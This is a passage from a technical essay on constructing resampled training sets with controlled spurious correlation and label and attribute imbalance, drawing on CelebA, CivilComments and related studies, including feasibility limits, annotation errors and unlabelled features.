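G₁/n = (d_sc + d_ls + d_cs − 1) / 2

G₂/n = (1 + d_cs − d_sc − d_ls) / 2

G₃/n = (1 + d_ls − d_sc − d_cs) / 2

G₄/n = (1 + d_sc − d_ls − d_cs) / 2

Suppose a researcher wants 1,000 photographs with degrees (0.8, 0.6, 0.7), again with blond hair as label value 1 and *Male* as attribute value 1. The equations give 550 blond men, 150 dark-haired men, 50 blond women and 250 dark-haired women. Label and attribute agree in 550 + 250 = 800 photographs, 550 + 50 = 600 show blond people, and 550 + 150 = 700 show men, which matches the chosen degrees.

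In this training set, 79% of the men but only 17% of the women are blond, so the correlation is the opposite of CelebA's and stronger (φ = 0.58 compared with −0.31). A researcher can therefore reverse a correlation in the source dataset as well as weaken or strengthen it.

### Combinations that cannot exist

The equations always have a solution, but some solutions include a negative group size. For the degrees (0.5, 0.9, 0.9) and n = 1,000, the group sizes are 650, 250, 250 and −150. If 90% of the examples have label 1 and 90% have attribute 1, at most 10% have label 0 and at most 10% have attribute 0. Label and attribute can therefore disagree in at most 20% of the examples, so d_sc must be at least 0.8.

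Requiring all four groups to be zero or larger gives the general limits:

|d_ls + d_cs − 1| ≤ d_sc ≤ 1 − |d_ls − d_cs|

Jiang and Teney plot the permitted combinations inside a cube whose three axes are the degrees, each running from 0 to 1. The combinations form a tetrahedron whose corners are the four training sets that consist of a single group: (1, 1, 1) for G₁, (0, 0, 1) for G₂, (0, 1, 0) for G₃ and (1, 0, 0) for G₄. Every other training set is a mixture of these four and lies between them. The tetrahedron fills one third of the cube, because it leaves out four corner pieces that each take up a sixth. The proportion is about the same on a coarse grid. If each degree can be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, 45 of the 125 combinations are possible.

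The possible values of d_sc span twice the share of the scarcest label or attribute value. If the scarcest value appears in 10% of the examples, the range is 0.2 wide.

| d_ls | d_cs | Lowest d_sc | Highest d_sc | d_sc if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
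| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.15 | 0.42 (as in CelebA) | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The value in the last column always lies within the range, because independent variables never produce a group with a negative size. A d_sc of 0.5, which can look like "no correlation", often falls outside the range. A researcher who wants two strong imbalances without a correlation should therefore aim for the value in the last column, not 0.5. With both shares at 0.75, a d_sc of 0.5 is just possible, but φ is then −0.33 and the training set has no examples with both values at 0.

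The limits are symmetrical in the three degrees. If d_sc and d_ls are both 0.9, d_cs has to be at least 0.8, so a training set can't combine a severe correlation with a severe label imbalance and keep the attribute balanced. This makes it hard to separate the effects of severe shifts, because some of the training sets needed to vary one shift while holding the others constant can't exist. For moderate shifts, with each degree set to 0.5 or 0.65, all eight combinations are possible.

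The shape of the region also affects randomly chosen tasks. Half of the degree combinations that Jiang and Teney use for CelebA are random draws from the tetrahedron, which is narrow near its corners. If every point in it is equally likely, d_sc falls below 0.1 or above 0.9 in only about 6% of draws, or about two in 30, compared with 20% if d_sc were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The other half hold two degrees at 0.5 and vary the third, which can then take any value from 0 to 1. Severe shifts are therefore better represented in that half, and a severe correlation occurs more often alone than mixed with other shifts.

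### How many examples the source can supply

A combination that is possible on paper may still need more examples than the source dataset has. If Aᵢ is the number available in group i, the largest possible training set is:

n_max = the smallest value of Aᵢ / (Gᵢ/n) over the four groups

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to retrain a classifier's last layer, reports 22,880 blond women in CelebA's official training photographs. Subtracting these and the known sizes of the smallest and largest groups from the training total leaves 66,874 dark-haired men. The table applies the limit to the degrees (0.8, 0.6, 0.7).

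| Group | Available | Required share | Largest n this group allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| blond men | 1,387 | 0.55 | 2,521 |
| dark-haired men | 66,874 | 0.15 | 445,826 |
| blond women | 22,880 | 0.05 | 457,600 |
| dark-haired women | 71,629 | 0.25 | 286,516 |

The source has more than 160,000 photographs, but so few show blond men that the training set is limited to about 2,500. In a balanced training set, blond men make up 25% of the photographs, so the limit is 5,548.

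The limit depends heavily on the direction of the correlation. If attribute value 1 stands for women instead of men, the same three numbers require 55% blond women and only 5% blond men. The limit rises to 27,740, eleven times as high, and the number of blond men available still determines it. A researcher who needs a strong correlation in either direction can get a much larger training set by following the direction already present in the source dataset.

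The test set takes examples from the same groups as the training set unless it has a separate source. Jiang and Teney make the balanced test set for their CelebA tasks half as large as the training set, so a task with 1,000 training photographs needs another 125 from each group for testing. If both sets come from one pool, the number of blond men needed rises from 55% of n to 67.5%, and the largest possible n falls from about 2,500 to about 2,050. Using CelebA's official test photographs avoids this, but Yazdan Parast and colleagues count only 180 blond men among them, which limits a balanced test set to 720 photographs.

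Any n up to the size of the smallest group works for all possible degrees, because no group can make up more than the whole training set. This removes the need to check every combination separately. With blond hair and *Male*, the limit is 1,387. Jiang and Teney's training sets for CelebA contain 200, 500 or 1,000 examples, which would fit within this limit even with the test examples added. Their artificial tasks use numbers drawn from normal distributions, so the supply is unlimited, and the training sets contain up to 10,000 examples.

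Jiang and Teney could not build all the tasks they wanted from MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by context, because it had too few examples. With cats and dogs as the label and indoor or outdoor settings as the attribute, they obtained 129 tasks, compared with 180 from the same procedure on Colored-MNIST. The equations do have a solution for degrees inside the tetrahedron, although Jiang and Teney describe the missing tasks as cases where they have none. A combination of degrees that needs too many examples at n = 500 also needs too many at n = 1,000, so the remaining MetaShift tasks contain a larger proportion of small training sets. An average over them is therefore not directly comparable with one over the complete set of CelebA tasks.

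### Ways to deal with a shortage

The most obvious way around the supply limit is to draw with replacement, so that the same photograph can enter the training set several times. A training set of 10,000 photographs with degrees (0.8, 0.6, 0.7) requires 5,500 photographs of blond men. Drawing that many times from 1,387 photographs produces about 1,361 different ones on average, each appearing about four times.

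The three degrees are then correct, but the group sizes are misleading. Blond men appear to be the largest group by far, but the 2,500 dark-haired women are more varied because few of their photographs are repeats. Undersampling would keep 500 blond men and might pick several copies of one photograph. If the results are bad for blond men, the researcher can't tell whether the correlation or the repetition caused them.

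Sampling with replacement causes repeats even when supply is sufficient. Of 550 blond men drawn with replacement, only about 454 would be different photographs, whereas 50 draws from the 22,880 blond women would almost all be different. Copies of one photograph can also end up in both the training and test sets if the sample is drawn before the test set is separated. Replacement is harmless when the groups are so large that repeats are rare, but then there is no shortage to deal with.

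Jiang and Teney appear to draw without replacement. They call the method "constrained subsampling" in their conference slides. If they had drawn with replacement, they could also have made all the MetaShift tasks, because each group would have needed only one photograph.

A smaller n avoids repeats and keeps the degrees intact, but it makes the small groups tiny. At n = 200, the same example has 110 blond men, 30 dark-haired men, 10 blond women and 50 dark-haired women. A model that misclassifies blond women after seeing ten of them may have learned the wrong clue or may have seen too few. To separate these two causes, the researcher can train a second model on a balanced set of the same size, with 50 photographs per group, though this doesn't show how a model would do with ten examples of every group. For a related reason, Wiles and colleagues treat the total number of training examples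 as a separate condition, and they found that it changes how methods compare. Hand-designed image alterations, such as random cropping and colour changes, did poorly when the training set shrank, while pretraining and learned alterations held up.

The third option is to choose another attribute pair. Besides an open mouth with lipstick, Jiang and Teney use *Attractive* with *Smiling*, *Black Hair* with *Male*, and *Oval Face* with *High Cheekbones*. Their toxicity tasks use mentions of men, women, Black people or white people as the attribute. A pair with larger groups allows larger training sets, but it also changes the problem. Black hair may be easier or harder to recognize than blond hair, and lipstick is a different kind of clue from gender, so two tasks with identical degrees can have very different error rates. This is an advantage for a study that needs many varied tasks, as theirs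 does. But data on oval faces doesn't help someone who wants to know how a hair-colour classifier treats blond men.

A smaller n is the best choice for most comparisons, because its effect shows in the group sizes and the researcher can test for it. Repeated photographs are easy to overlook when researchers report only the degrees and the total.

### Rounding, seeds and source splits

Each group must contain a whole number of examples, but the equations can give fractions. For example, with n = 500 and degrees (0.95, 0.5, 0.5), the targets are 475 examples in which label and attribute agree, 250 with label 1 and 250 with attribute 1. Although these targets are whole numbers, the group sizes come out as 237.5, 12.5, 12.5 and 237.5. The group sizes are whole only when the three target counts and n add up to an even number.

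Rounding all four groups down gives 498 examples, and rounding them all up gives 502. To keep n at 500, one can round down and then give the missing examples to the groups with the largest remainders. Rounding has a tiny effect on the degrees, but it can change the relative size of small groups a lot. With a d_sc of 0.99, the two small groups have 2.5 examples each, so rounding one up to three instead of down to two makes it 50% larger.

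The random seed determines which examples enter the training set. When a group has only 50 photographs, a sample that happens to include many clear, well-lit ones may give a better result than another. Wiles and colleagues run each setting with five seeds and, for correlated and low-data settings, draw a new sample from the scarce region each time, so their reported spread includes variation from sampling. Training on the same photographs with five different sets of starting weights would capture only the randomness of training, and the spread would probably be too small.

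The choice of source split also matters. CelebA's official splits keep each celebrity's photographs together. If a researcher merges them and divides the result at random, photographs of one person can appear in both the training and test sets. The risk is greatest for blond men, because a task can use a large share of the available photographs of them. Recognizing a person seen in training would then help the model predict hair colour, and the worst-group error would look lower than it should. For CivilComments, drawing training and test examples from separate official splits at least prevents the same comment from appearing in both.

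Jiang and Teney describe the construction without specifying how they round, how they handle seeds or which official splits they draw from. These details matter little for building new tasks, but reproducing theirs exactly requires the released code or, better, the list of examples in each task.

### What other recipes hold fixed

Fixing n and the three degrees is only one way to build a shifted training set. Any such set has a total number of examples, a number of counterexamples (examples whose label and attribute break the usual pattern) and a share of counterexamples. Any two of these determine the third, so no method can vary one and hold the other two constant.

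Jiang and Teney's tool keeps the total number of examples fixed. If d_sc falls from 0.95 to 0.75 at n = 1,000, with label and attribute balanced, counterexamples rise from 50 to 250 and examples that fit the pattern fall from 950 to 750. Since both numbers change, a drop in error could come from having more counterexamples or from having fewer examples that fit the pattern.

Wiles and colleagues, who add N uncorrelated examples to all the correlated ones, let the total grow. For two balanced binary variables, half of the added examples agree with the pattern by chance. If there are M correlated examples, then:

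d_sc = (M + N/2) / (M + N)

With M = 10,000, an N of 100 gives 50 counterexamples, a d_sc of 0.995 and a total of 10,100. An N of 10,000 gives 5,000 counterexamples, a d_sc of 0.75 and a total of 20,000. The training set barely grows while N is small but doubles when N reaches 10,000, so part of any improvement may come from having more data. But the design matches a practical situation in which someone has a biased collection and wants to know how much gathering N unbiased examples would help. Wiles and colleagues build low-data drift the same way, using all examples from the common region plus N from the scarce one.

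In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) fix the strength of the correlation and instead vary which kinds of shift occur together and which attributes they affect. Every training set with a spurious correlation contains 1% counterexamples, which corresponds to a d_sc of 0.99 for a balanced binary pair. Each dataset has one label and three other attributes, and each shift affects a different attribute. In a CelebA task with gender as the label, for example, hair colour could be correlated with gender while one value of *Smiling* is scarce and one hair style is absent. There are 9 ways to apply one of three shifts to one of three attributes, 18 ways to combine two shifts and 6 ways to combine all three, which makes 33 training sets per dataset.

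The word "concurrent" therefore means different things in the two studies. Jiang and Teney treat the three shifts as properties of one label and one attribute, so the shifts limit each other in the way the tetrahedron describes. For Jeon and colleagues, they are properties of different attributes, which allows combinations that a single binary attribute can't have. If one of a binary attribute's two values is missing (d_cs is 0 or 1), the attribute is the same for every training example and can't be correlated with anything, so a missing value and a spurious correlation can occur together only if they involve different attributes. However, the design used by Jeon and colleagues has no scale of severity for the correlation, so it can't show whether a method that copes with 10% counterexamples fails at 1%.

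In CelebA and DeepFashion, a clothing dataset, all the attributes that Jeon and colleagues use are binary, so leaving out one value gives a training set with, for example, only smiling people. Wiles and colleagues' definition of unseen data shift excludes this case. The same term therefore refers to a harder problem in these two datasets than in dSprites, where a model still sees two of three colours.

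Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose the four group sizes directly. Their CelebA* training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 dark-haired men, 100 blond men and 100 dark-haired women. They wanted two small groups instead of CelebA's one, and a smaller set reduced the computation needed to process the images with CLIP, a large pretrained image-and-text model. The degrees are about (0.02, 0.5, 0.5), with a φ of −0.96. CelebA* has a far stronger correlation than CelebA but no label or attribute imbalance, so a difference between results on the two datasets can't be attributed to the correlation alone.

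The dataset called simply CelebA is itself resampled. As in an earlier study, it contains all 24,267 blond people in the training photographs and an equal number of people without blond hair (12,426 women and 11,841 men). This balances the hair-color labels, raising d_ls from 0.15 to 0.50, but it also lowers the share of men from 42% to 27%, because the discarded dark-haired people included most of the men in the dataset. The correlation also becomes stronger, with φ changing from −0.31 to −0.48. Solving the equations with d_cs and φ as targets would have avoided these side effects.

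Jiang and Teney also have one set of tasks in which they don't choose the degrees. They use OfficeHome, which contains 65 kinds of object in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. They pick two objects and two styles at random, for example pens and knives in art and clip art, and take the available examples. The degrees depend on how many examples OfficeHome has of each object in each style.

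| Recipe | Held fixed | Allowed to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Teney, main tasks | total size (200, 500 or 1,000 for CelebA) | degrees, and with them the share and number of counterexamples |
| Wiles and colleagues | number of correlated examples | total size, share and number of counterexamples |
| Jeon and colleagues | 1% counterexamples in each correlation | kinds of shift and the attributes that carry them |
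| Yazdan Parast and colleagues, CelebA* | all four group sizes | nothing |
| Jiang and Teney, OfficeHome | number of objects and styles | total size and all three degrees |

The best recipe depends on the question. A fixed total shows most clearly how error grows with the strength of a shift, provided the researcher reports the group sizes along with the degrees. Wiles and colleagues' recipe is better for deciding how many unbiased examples to collect. Studying a missing value together with a correlation requires separate attributes.

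### More than two values or more than one attribute

The four equations determine the group sizes only because there are four groups. With K label values and M attribute values, there are K × M groups. Fixing the total and the share of every label and attribute value still leaves (K − 1)(M − 1) numbers undetermined, which describe how label and attribute depend on each other. For two binary variables, this is a single number, and d_sc provides it. With three shapes and three colours, there are four such numbers, so one agreement value leaves three undetermined.

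For example, a set might contain 900 dSprites drawings in which squares are usually red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue. Each shape and each colour makes up a third of the set, and 80% of the drawings follow the pattern. The next table shows two ways to meet these conditions. The first number in each cell is for an even arrangement, and the second is for a one-sided one.

| | Red | Yellow | Blue |
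|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 240 / 240 | 30 / 60 | 30 / 0 |
| Ellipse | 30 / 0 | 240 / 240 | 30 / 60 |
| Heart | 30 / 60 | 30 / 0 | 240 / 240 |

The two arrangements have the same shares and agreement, but the one-sided arrangement has three empty groups. Its blue drawings are never squares, so colour carries more information about shape. The normalized mutual information is 0.54, compared with 0.42 for the even arrangement. If the test set covers all nine groups, a model trained on the one-sided arrangement would also be tested on three combinations missing from its training set.

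Choosing between such arrangements requires another rule. The simplest is to spread the examples as evenly as the chosen shares allow, which statisticians call maximum entropy. Here it gives the even arrangement. Wiles and colleagues' recipe gives the same result if the correlated examples are divided evenly among the three pairs, because the added examples spread equally over all nine groups. The maximum-entropy rule leaves no group empty unless the conditions require it, but it may need many examples of a combination that is rare in the source.

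The researcher can also stay close to the source dataset by using iterative proportional fitting. This method starts with the number of available examples in each group and multiplies whole rows and columns of these counts by factors until the shares of labels and attributes match the targets. It changes how common each value is but preserves the pattern of association between labels and attributes, so it suits studies of imbalance alone. A study of correlation also needs a target for the association itself. If neither rule fits, the researcher can write down every group size, as Yazdan Parast and colleagues do for four groups. For NICO++, which has 60 object classes and six kinds of surroundings, that would mean choosing 360 numbers.

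Adding attributes causes a similar problem. A binary label and two binary attributes form eight groups. The total, the three shares and the agreement of each attribute with the label give six equations, so two numbers are still undetermined. They describe how the attributes occur together, for example whether men in the training set smile more often than women with the same hair colour. Making the attributes independent among examples with the same label fixes both numbers. Each group size can then be calculated from the separate degrees, and none is negative as long as each attribute's own degrees are possible. Jeon and colleagues use a related rule when they study a single shift, keeping all the other attributes evenly distributed.

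The supply limit becomes stricter with each added attribute. If smiling and hair style were added, the four binary variables would divide CelebA into 16 groups, and the 1,387 blond men would have to cover four of them. Jeon and colleagues report that they could not use more attributes in CelebA and DeepFashion because there were too few examples. To compare kinds of shift on training sets of equal size, they had to rely mainly on dSprites and CelebA. Jiang and Teney leave extending their work to more classes and attributes for the future.

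## What the annotations leave uncontrolled

The three degrees of shift determine how many examples of each group a training set contains, but not what those examples look like. Resampling relies on Wiles and colleagues' assumption that the examples within a group follow the same distribution in training and test. Drawing both sets at random from one source guarantees this only for the groups as the annotators recorded them.

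### Reversing a shift between known groups

If only the shares of the groups change, anyone who knows the groups can reverse the change. Let p_g be the share of group g in training, q_g its share in the test, and L_g the average loss of some fixed model on that group. L_g is the same in both distributions, so the average test loss is:

Σ q_g · L_g = Σ p_g · (q_g / p_g) · L_g

Weighting each training example by q_g / p_g therefore turns a training average into an estimate of the test average. The table shows this weighting for the 1,000 photographs with degrees (0.8, 0.6, 0.7) and a balanced test set.

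| Group | Training photographs | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| blond men | 550 | 0.45 | 250 |
| dark-haired men | 150 | 1.67 | 250 |
| blond women | 50 | 5.00 | 250 |
| dark-haired women | 250 | 1.00 | 250 |

Like undersampling and oversampling, weighting cannot restore variety. If the loss varies equally within every group, the weighted average is only as precise as an average over about 490 photographs from a balanced set. If a group is missing from the training data, p_g is zero and the group's weight is undefined.

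Resampled tasks favour methods that use group annotations. GroupDRO, undersampling, oversampling and logit adjustment all receive the recorded label and attribute, the two variables that the builder of the task altered. Wiles and colleagues note that the weights also require the true frequencies of the attributes, and that researchers often assume all combinations are equally common. With a balanced test set, that assumption is correct by construction. Someone with scans from a new hospital has neither advantage, because nobody has listed what differs between the hospitals. When these methods beat ERM on a resampled task, the gap measures how much group annotations help when they cover exactly what changed.

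### How reliable the CelebA annotations are

To check CelebA's annotations, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently judge all forty attributes on 1,000 photographs. They also found 5,068 pairs of CelebA pictures that show the same photograph of a face with different brightness or editing, and counted how often CelebA's values differed between the two copies. To allow for rare attributes, they divided this count by the number of differences expected from random values with the same frequencies, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than random.

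The table gives their results for *Blond Hair* and for the eight attributes in Jiang and Teney's CelebA tasks.

| Attribute | Two annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicates differed (of 5,068) | Inconsistency (1 = random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.14 |
| Oval Face | 466 | 535 | 0.29 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.19 |
| Black Hair | 232 | 270 | 0.14 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.08 |
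| Wearing Lipstick | 133 | 159 | 0.06 |
| Blond Hair | 101 | 112 | 0.08 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 17 | 178 | 0.07 |

For *High Cheekbones*, the two annotators agreed no more often than chance, yet CelebA's values for duplicate images match far more often than chance would predict. The labelling company may have followed some rule, or the same person may have judged both copies, but outsiders can't recover any such rule from the attribute's name. Jiang and Teney use *Oval Face* as the label and *High Cheekbones* as the attribute in 180 of their 720 CelebA tasks. The worst-group error in those tasks measures how well a model reproduces the company's judgments, and it is hard to say whether it measures anything else.

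For the third check, Wu and colleagues took the twelve attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. They drew at least 500 photographs for each recorded value of each attribute, and two people settled on the correct value for each photograph. Error rates often differed greatly between the two values of an attribute. The recorded value was wrong for 43% of the photographs marked *Bald*, compared with 0.4% of those marked not bald. For *Male*, it was wrong for 21 of 500 recorded men (4.2%) and 1 of 563 recorded women (0.2%).

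Some of these may not be mistakes by the original annotators. Wu and colleagues judged cropped faces, so they counted a necklace annotation as an error if the necklace was visible only in the full picture. But *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) shows inconsistent values in CelebA even for attributes as simple as hats, beards and eyeglasses. Its examples are the pictures with the most suspicious annotations, so they confirm that such errors exist but don't show how common they are.

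Another quarter of Jiang and Teney's CelebA tasks use whether the mouth is open as the label. In the audit, 21% of the photographs recorded as showing a closed mouth showed an open one, while only 1.6% of those recorded as open were wrong. (The abstract by Wu and colleagues swaps the two rates, but their table and later text agree with the rates given here.) At these rates, about 60% of the photographs in a training set with a d_ls of 0.5 show open mouths. A worst-group error of 21% could come from a model that judges every mouth correctly, because about 21% of its answers on the photographs recorded as closed would be counted as errors.

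### What errors do to a constructed task

Two invented error rates show how wrong attribute values distort a task. In the first illustration, 10% of the recorded attribute values are wrong, regardless of label and value. A training set with a nominal agreement of 0.90 then has a true agreement of:

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82

When 90% of the recorded agreements and 10% of the recorded disagreements are real agreements, a nominal agreement of 0.99 is actually 0.89, and no choice of group sizes can raise the true value above 0.90. A study that compares nominal agreements of 0.99 and 0.90 would actually compare 0.89 and 0.82. True counterexamples make up 18% of the nominal 0.90 set, and half of them are in the groups recorded as fitting the pattern, where oversampling gives them no extra weight.

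Labelling errors do more damage when they move examples from a large group into a small one. If annotators had marked 2% of CelebA's 22,880 blond women as men, about 458 of the 1,387 photographs labelled "blond men", or a third, would show women. Errors in hair colour could have the same effect, since marking 1% of the 66,874 dark-haired men as blond would add another 669 mislabelled photographs to the group.

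Resampling can then multiply the errors. With degrees (0.8, 0.6, 0.7), a training set of 1,000 has 550 "blond men", of whom about 180 would be women. The true d_sc would be 0.62 instead of 0.8, and the true d_cs 0.52 instead of 0.7. The balanced test set would also include blond women recorded as men. A network that relies on gender would usually classify these women correctly, so if it misclassified 60% of the real blond men, the measured error for the group would be only about 40%.

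The audit suggests that a rate of 2% is possible, since its figures, applied to the whole training set, imply that CelebA records about 3% of women as men. But if 3% of women were misrecorded independently in each picture, about 160 of the duplicate pairs would differ on *Male*, and only 12 did. Either the rate is much lower or the same ambiguous faces cause the same error in both copies. Neither check measured errors among blond men separately, so the share of wrong entries in the most important group of the most common benchmark is unknown. Someone could count the errors in that group's 1,387 photographs in a day or two.

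Wiles and colleagues corrupt labels on purpose to measure the effect of a known amount of noise, but this doesn't remove the errors already in the source. Cleaning the labels can remove them. Wu and colleagues corrected the open-mouth labels across CelebA by combining classifiers with human checks, and had to inspect 60,858 images, 30% of the collection, by hand. They also dropped 166 unusable images and marked 797 in which the mouth was not visible. A model trained on the corrected labels reached a higher accuracy than earlier studies had reported for this attribute.

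### Disagreement over toxicity

In CivilComments, it is often unjustified to treat a rater's disagreement with the majority as an error. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) sorts the reasons for disagreement into differences between raters, problems with the comment, unclear instructions and true randomness. Adding raters reduces the effect of randomness but does not settle whose judgment should count.

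Toxicity scores depend partly on who the raters are. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* compared African American raters and LGBTQ raters with a control pool from neither group. In each comparison, the pools' average toxicity scores differed by at least one point on more than 12% of the comments, while their average scores for threats and profanity differed that much on less than 1%. According to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023), the African American and LGBTQ pools both rated the comments as more toxic than the control pool did.

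The same review gives agreement scores for other collections, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Raters of Wikipedia discussion comments reached 0.5, and raters of tweets reached 0.25. Researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech reached only 0.38, so better instructions alone probably would not resolve the disagreement.

The main difficulty for resampling is that annotator disagreement varies with the attribute. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, 71% of the comments with high disagreement between pools mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those without disagreement. Uncertain labels are therefore more common in the groups that mention women or Black people than in the others. A model may do worse on comments that mention an identity because it learned a shortcut or because their labels are less stable, and worst-group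 error does not separate these two causes.

Majority labels also depend on chance. If 40% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, a majority of ten randomly chosen raters will still call it toxic about 17% of the time. The files include the fraction of raters behind each label, unlike CelebA's, so a researcher can sample only comments with clear majorities and see whether the difference between groups shrinks. This makes the task easier and less like real moderation, but it helps separate the two causes.

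### Features without an annotation

A photograph has many properties besides the two that define its group. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, write that most blond people in CelebA are women with long hair, but they give no counts. None of CelebA's forty attributes records hair length, so nobody can balance it by resampling with the existing annotations.

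A second feature can vary with the attribute, as gender does with lipstick. In Wu and colleagues' duplicates, 48% of the pictures have the value *Wearing Lipstick* and 44% have the value *Male*. If none of the men wear lipstick, then everyone with lipstick is a woman and 85% of the people without it are men. A task that links lipstick to open mouths with a d_sc of 0.9, with both otherwise balanced, would then also link gender to open mouths with an agreement of 0.84, a second spurious correlation that the researcher did not ask for. Because the balanced test set breaks both links together, it can show that the model fails, but not whether the model used lipstick, gender or both.

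A feature that correlates with the label is harder to notice. Suppose that 80% of blond women and 60% of dark-haired women have long hair, while 10% of men do regardless of hair colour. In a set with four equal groups, 56% of the long-haired people are blond, compared with 46% of the short-haired people. Hair length predicts hair colour equally well in the training and test sets, because both come from the same groups. A model that uses this shortcut scores slightly better, even though it is no better at recognising hair colour itself. Only a test set from another source, or one with new annotations, would reveal the problem.

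Networks seem to learn features that they have no labels for. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) trained a network to classify hair colour in CelebA and plotted how it represented the photographs just before its final layer. Among people without blond hair, young people and people with beards formed separate regions, although the network had received no labels for age or beards. The plot shows that the network contains this information, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it to classify hair colour.

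Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* that resampling can make gender independent of each labelled object in a picture, but not of combinations of objects or of unlabelled properties such as the colours of the scene. Their tests used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 28,487 training images, 13,487 test images and 51 kinds of object. As an alternative to resampling, they used an image generator to replace the person in each scene, making one version with a woman and one with a man. Everything outside the replaced area, labelled or not, then occurs equally often with women and men.

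They measured bias with a ratio and with leakage. For the ratio, they hid the people in the test images and compared how often the model predicted men and women. A ratio of 1 is unbiased. Leakage is how much more the model's predicted objects reveal about a person's gender than the true objects do. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 image network, with accuracy measured as mean average precision.

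| Training data | Accuracy | Ratio (1 = unbiased) | Leakage (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Oversampled | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Subsampled | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Original plus generated | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Generated only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Both kinds of resampling reduced the bias without removing it, and lowered accuracy. This is consistent with the argument about unlabelled features but does not prove it. Subsampling also discards data, and Hirota and colleagues attribute its high leakage to the loss of variety. The generated set keeps every scene, so it differs from the subsampled set in size as well as in balance.

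Generated images also add an unlabelled feature, the traces of editing. Hirota and colleagues altered random body parts in test images without changing anyone's gender. The ratio of men to women predicted by the network trained on both original and generated images fell from 3.7 to 1.5, while the ratio for the network trained only on generated images barely changed (1.9 to 1.8). The collection has more men than women, so most of the images added to balance it show women, and the first network had apparently learned to associate editing with women.

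### Shifts inside the smallest group

The assumption about fixed groups can also fail because the examples in a group change. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) deliberately made such changes in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. In their version of CelebA, blond men never wear glasses in the training set and always do in the test set. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl, such as mallards, in the training set and seabirds, such as gulls, in the test set. They left the other groups unchanged.

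They compared their method with four others that use group annotations: GroupDRO; LISA, which blends pairs of training examples; DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data; and PDE, which starts from a balanced set and expands it in stages. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CelebA | CelebA, glasses shift | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, species shift |
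|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| LISA | 89.3 | 60.6 | 89.2 | 79.1 |
| DFR | 80.7 | 50.3 | 90.2 | 89.2 |
| PDE | 91.0 | 56.3 | 90.3 | 84.4 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4 | 72.1 | 90.8 | 93.7 |

On CelebA, the four existing methods lost about 29 to 35 points of worst-group accuracy. Glasses are unrelated to hair colour, and describing the task by label and gender would leave them out. Reweighting cannot help, because the training set has no blond men with glasses. GroupDRO's average accuracy hardly changed (92.6% to 92.4%), so the failure shows only in the worst group.

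The shift is extreme, since the share of people with glasses is very unlikely to go from none to all in reality. The figures also rest on few photographs, because CelebA has only 1,749 blond men across all its official splits and few of them wear glasses. PDE's result varied by 11 points between runs. But a drop of about 30 points in all four methods is too large and too consistent to be due to sampling chance. Annotation error is also an unlikely cause, because Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about eyeglasses in only 3 of 1,000 photographs, the fewest for any attribute.

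On Waterbirds, GroupDRO unexpectedly did better with the shift than without it. Jo and colleagues traced this to three land species, including the Eastern Towhee, that the original dataset labels as waterbirds. With corrected labels, GroupDRO reached 94.1% without the shift and 91.7% with it. The wrong labels had lowered its score by 3.5 points, more than the 2.4 points lost to the change of species.

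GroupDRO prepares a model for any mixture of the training groups but treats each group as fixed. Jo and colleagues also let the examples move. During training, they shift the network's internal representation of each example in the direction that raises its loss, up to a distance of:

ε_g = ε / √n_g

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and ε sets the overall strength. A small group gives a less reliable picture of what its members look like, so its examples may move further. In CelebA, the limit for blond men is about seven times the limit for dark-haired women. The method still lost 18 points to the glasses, so it reduces the problem without solving it.

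A builder of resampled tasks can check a result the same way. Because *Eyeglasses* is annotated, the builder can make two training sets that have identical group sizes for hair colour and gender and differ only in who wears glasses. If a method's ranking changes between them, the three degrees do not describe the task well enough.

### Availability of the spurious feature

Even with perfect annotations and unchanged groups, the degrees of shift do not fix availability, or how easily a model picks up the spurious feature. Jiang and Teney later give it to their algorithm selector as an input. In their synthetic data it has an exact definition. Each example consists of d core numbers that scatter around the label y with variance σ_c², and d spurious numbers that scatter around the attribute a with variance σ_a². The availability is:

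r = σ_c² / σ_a²

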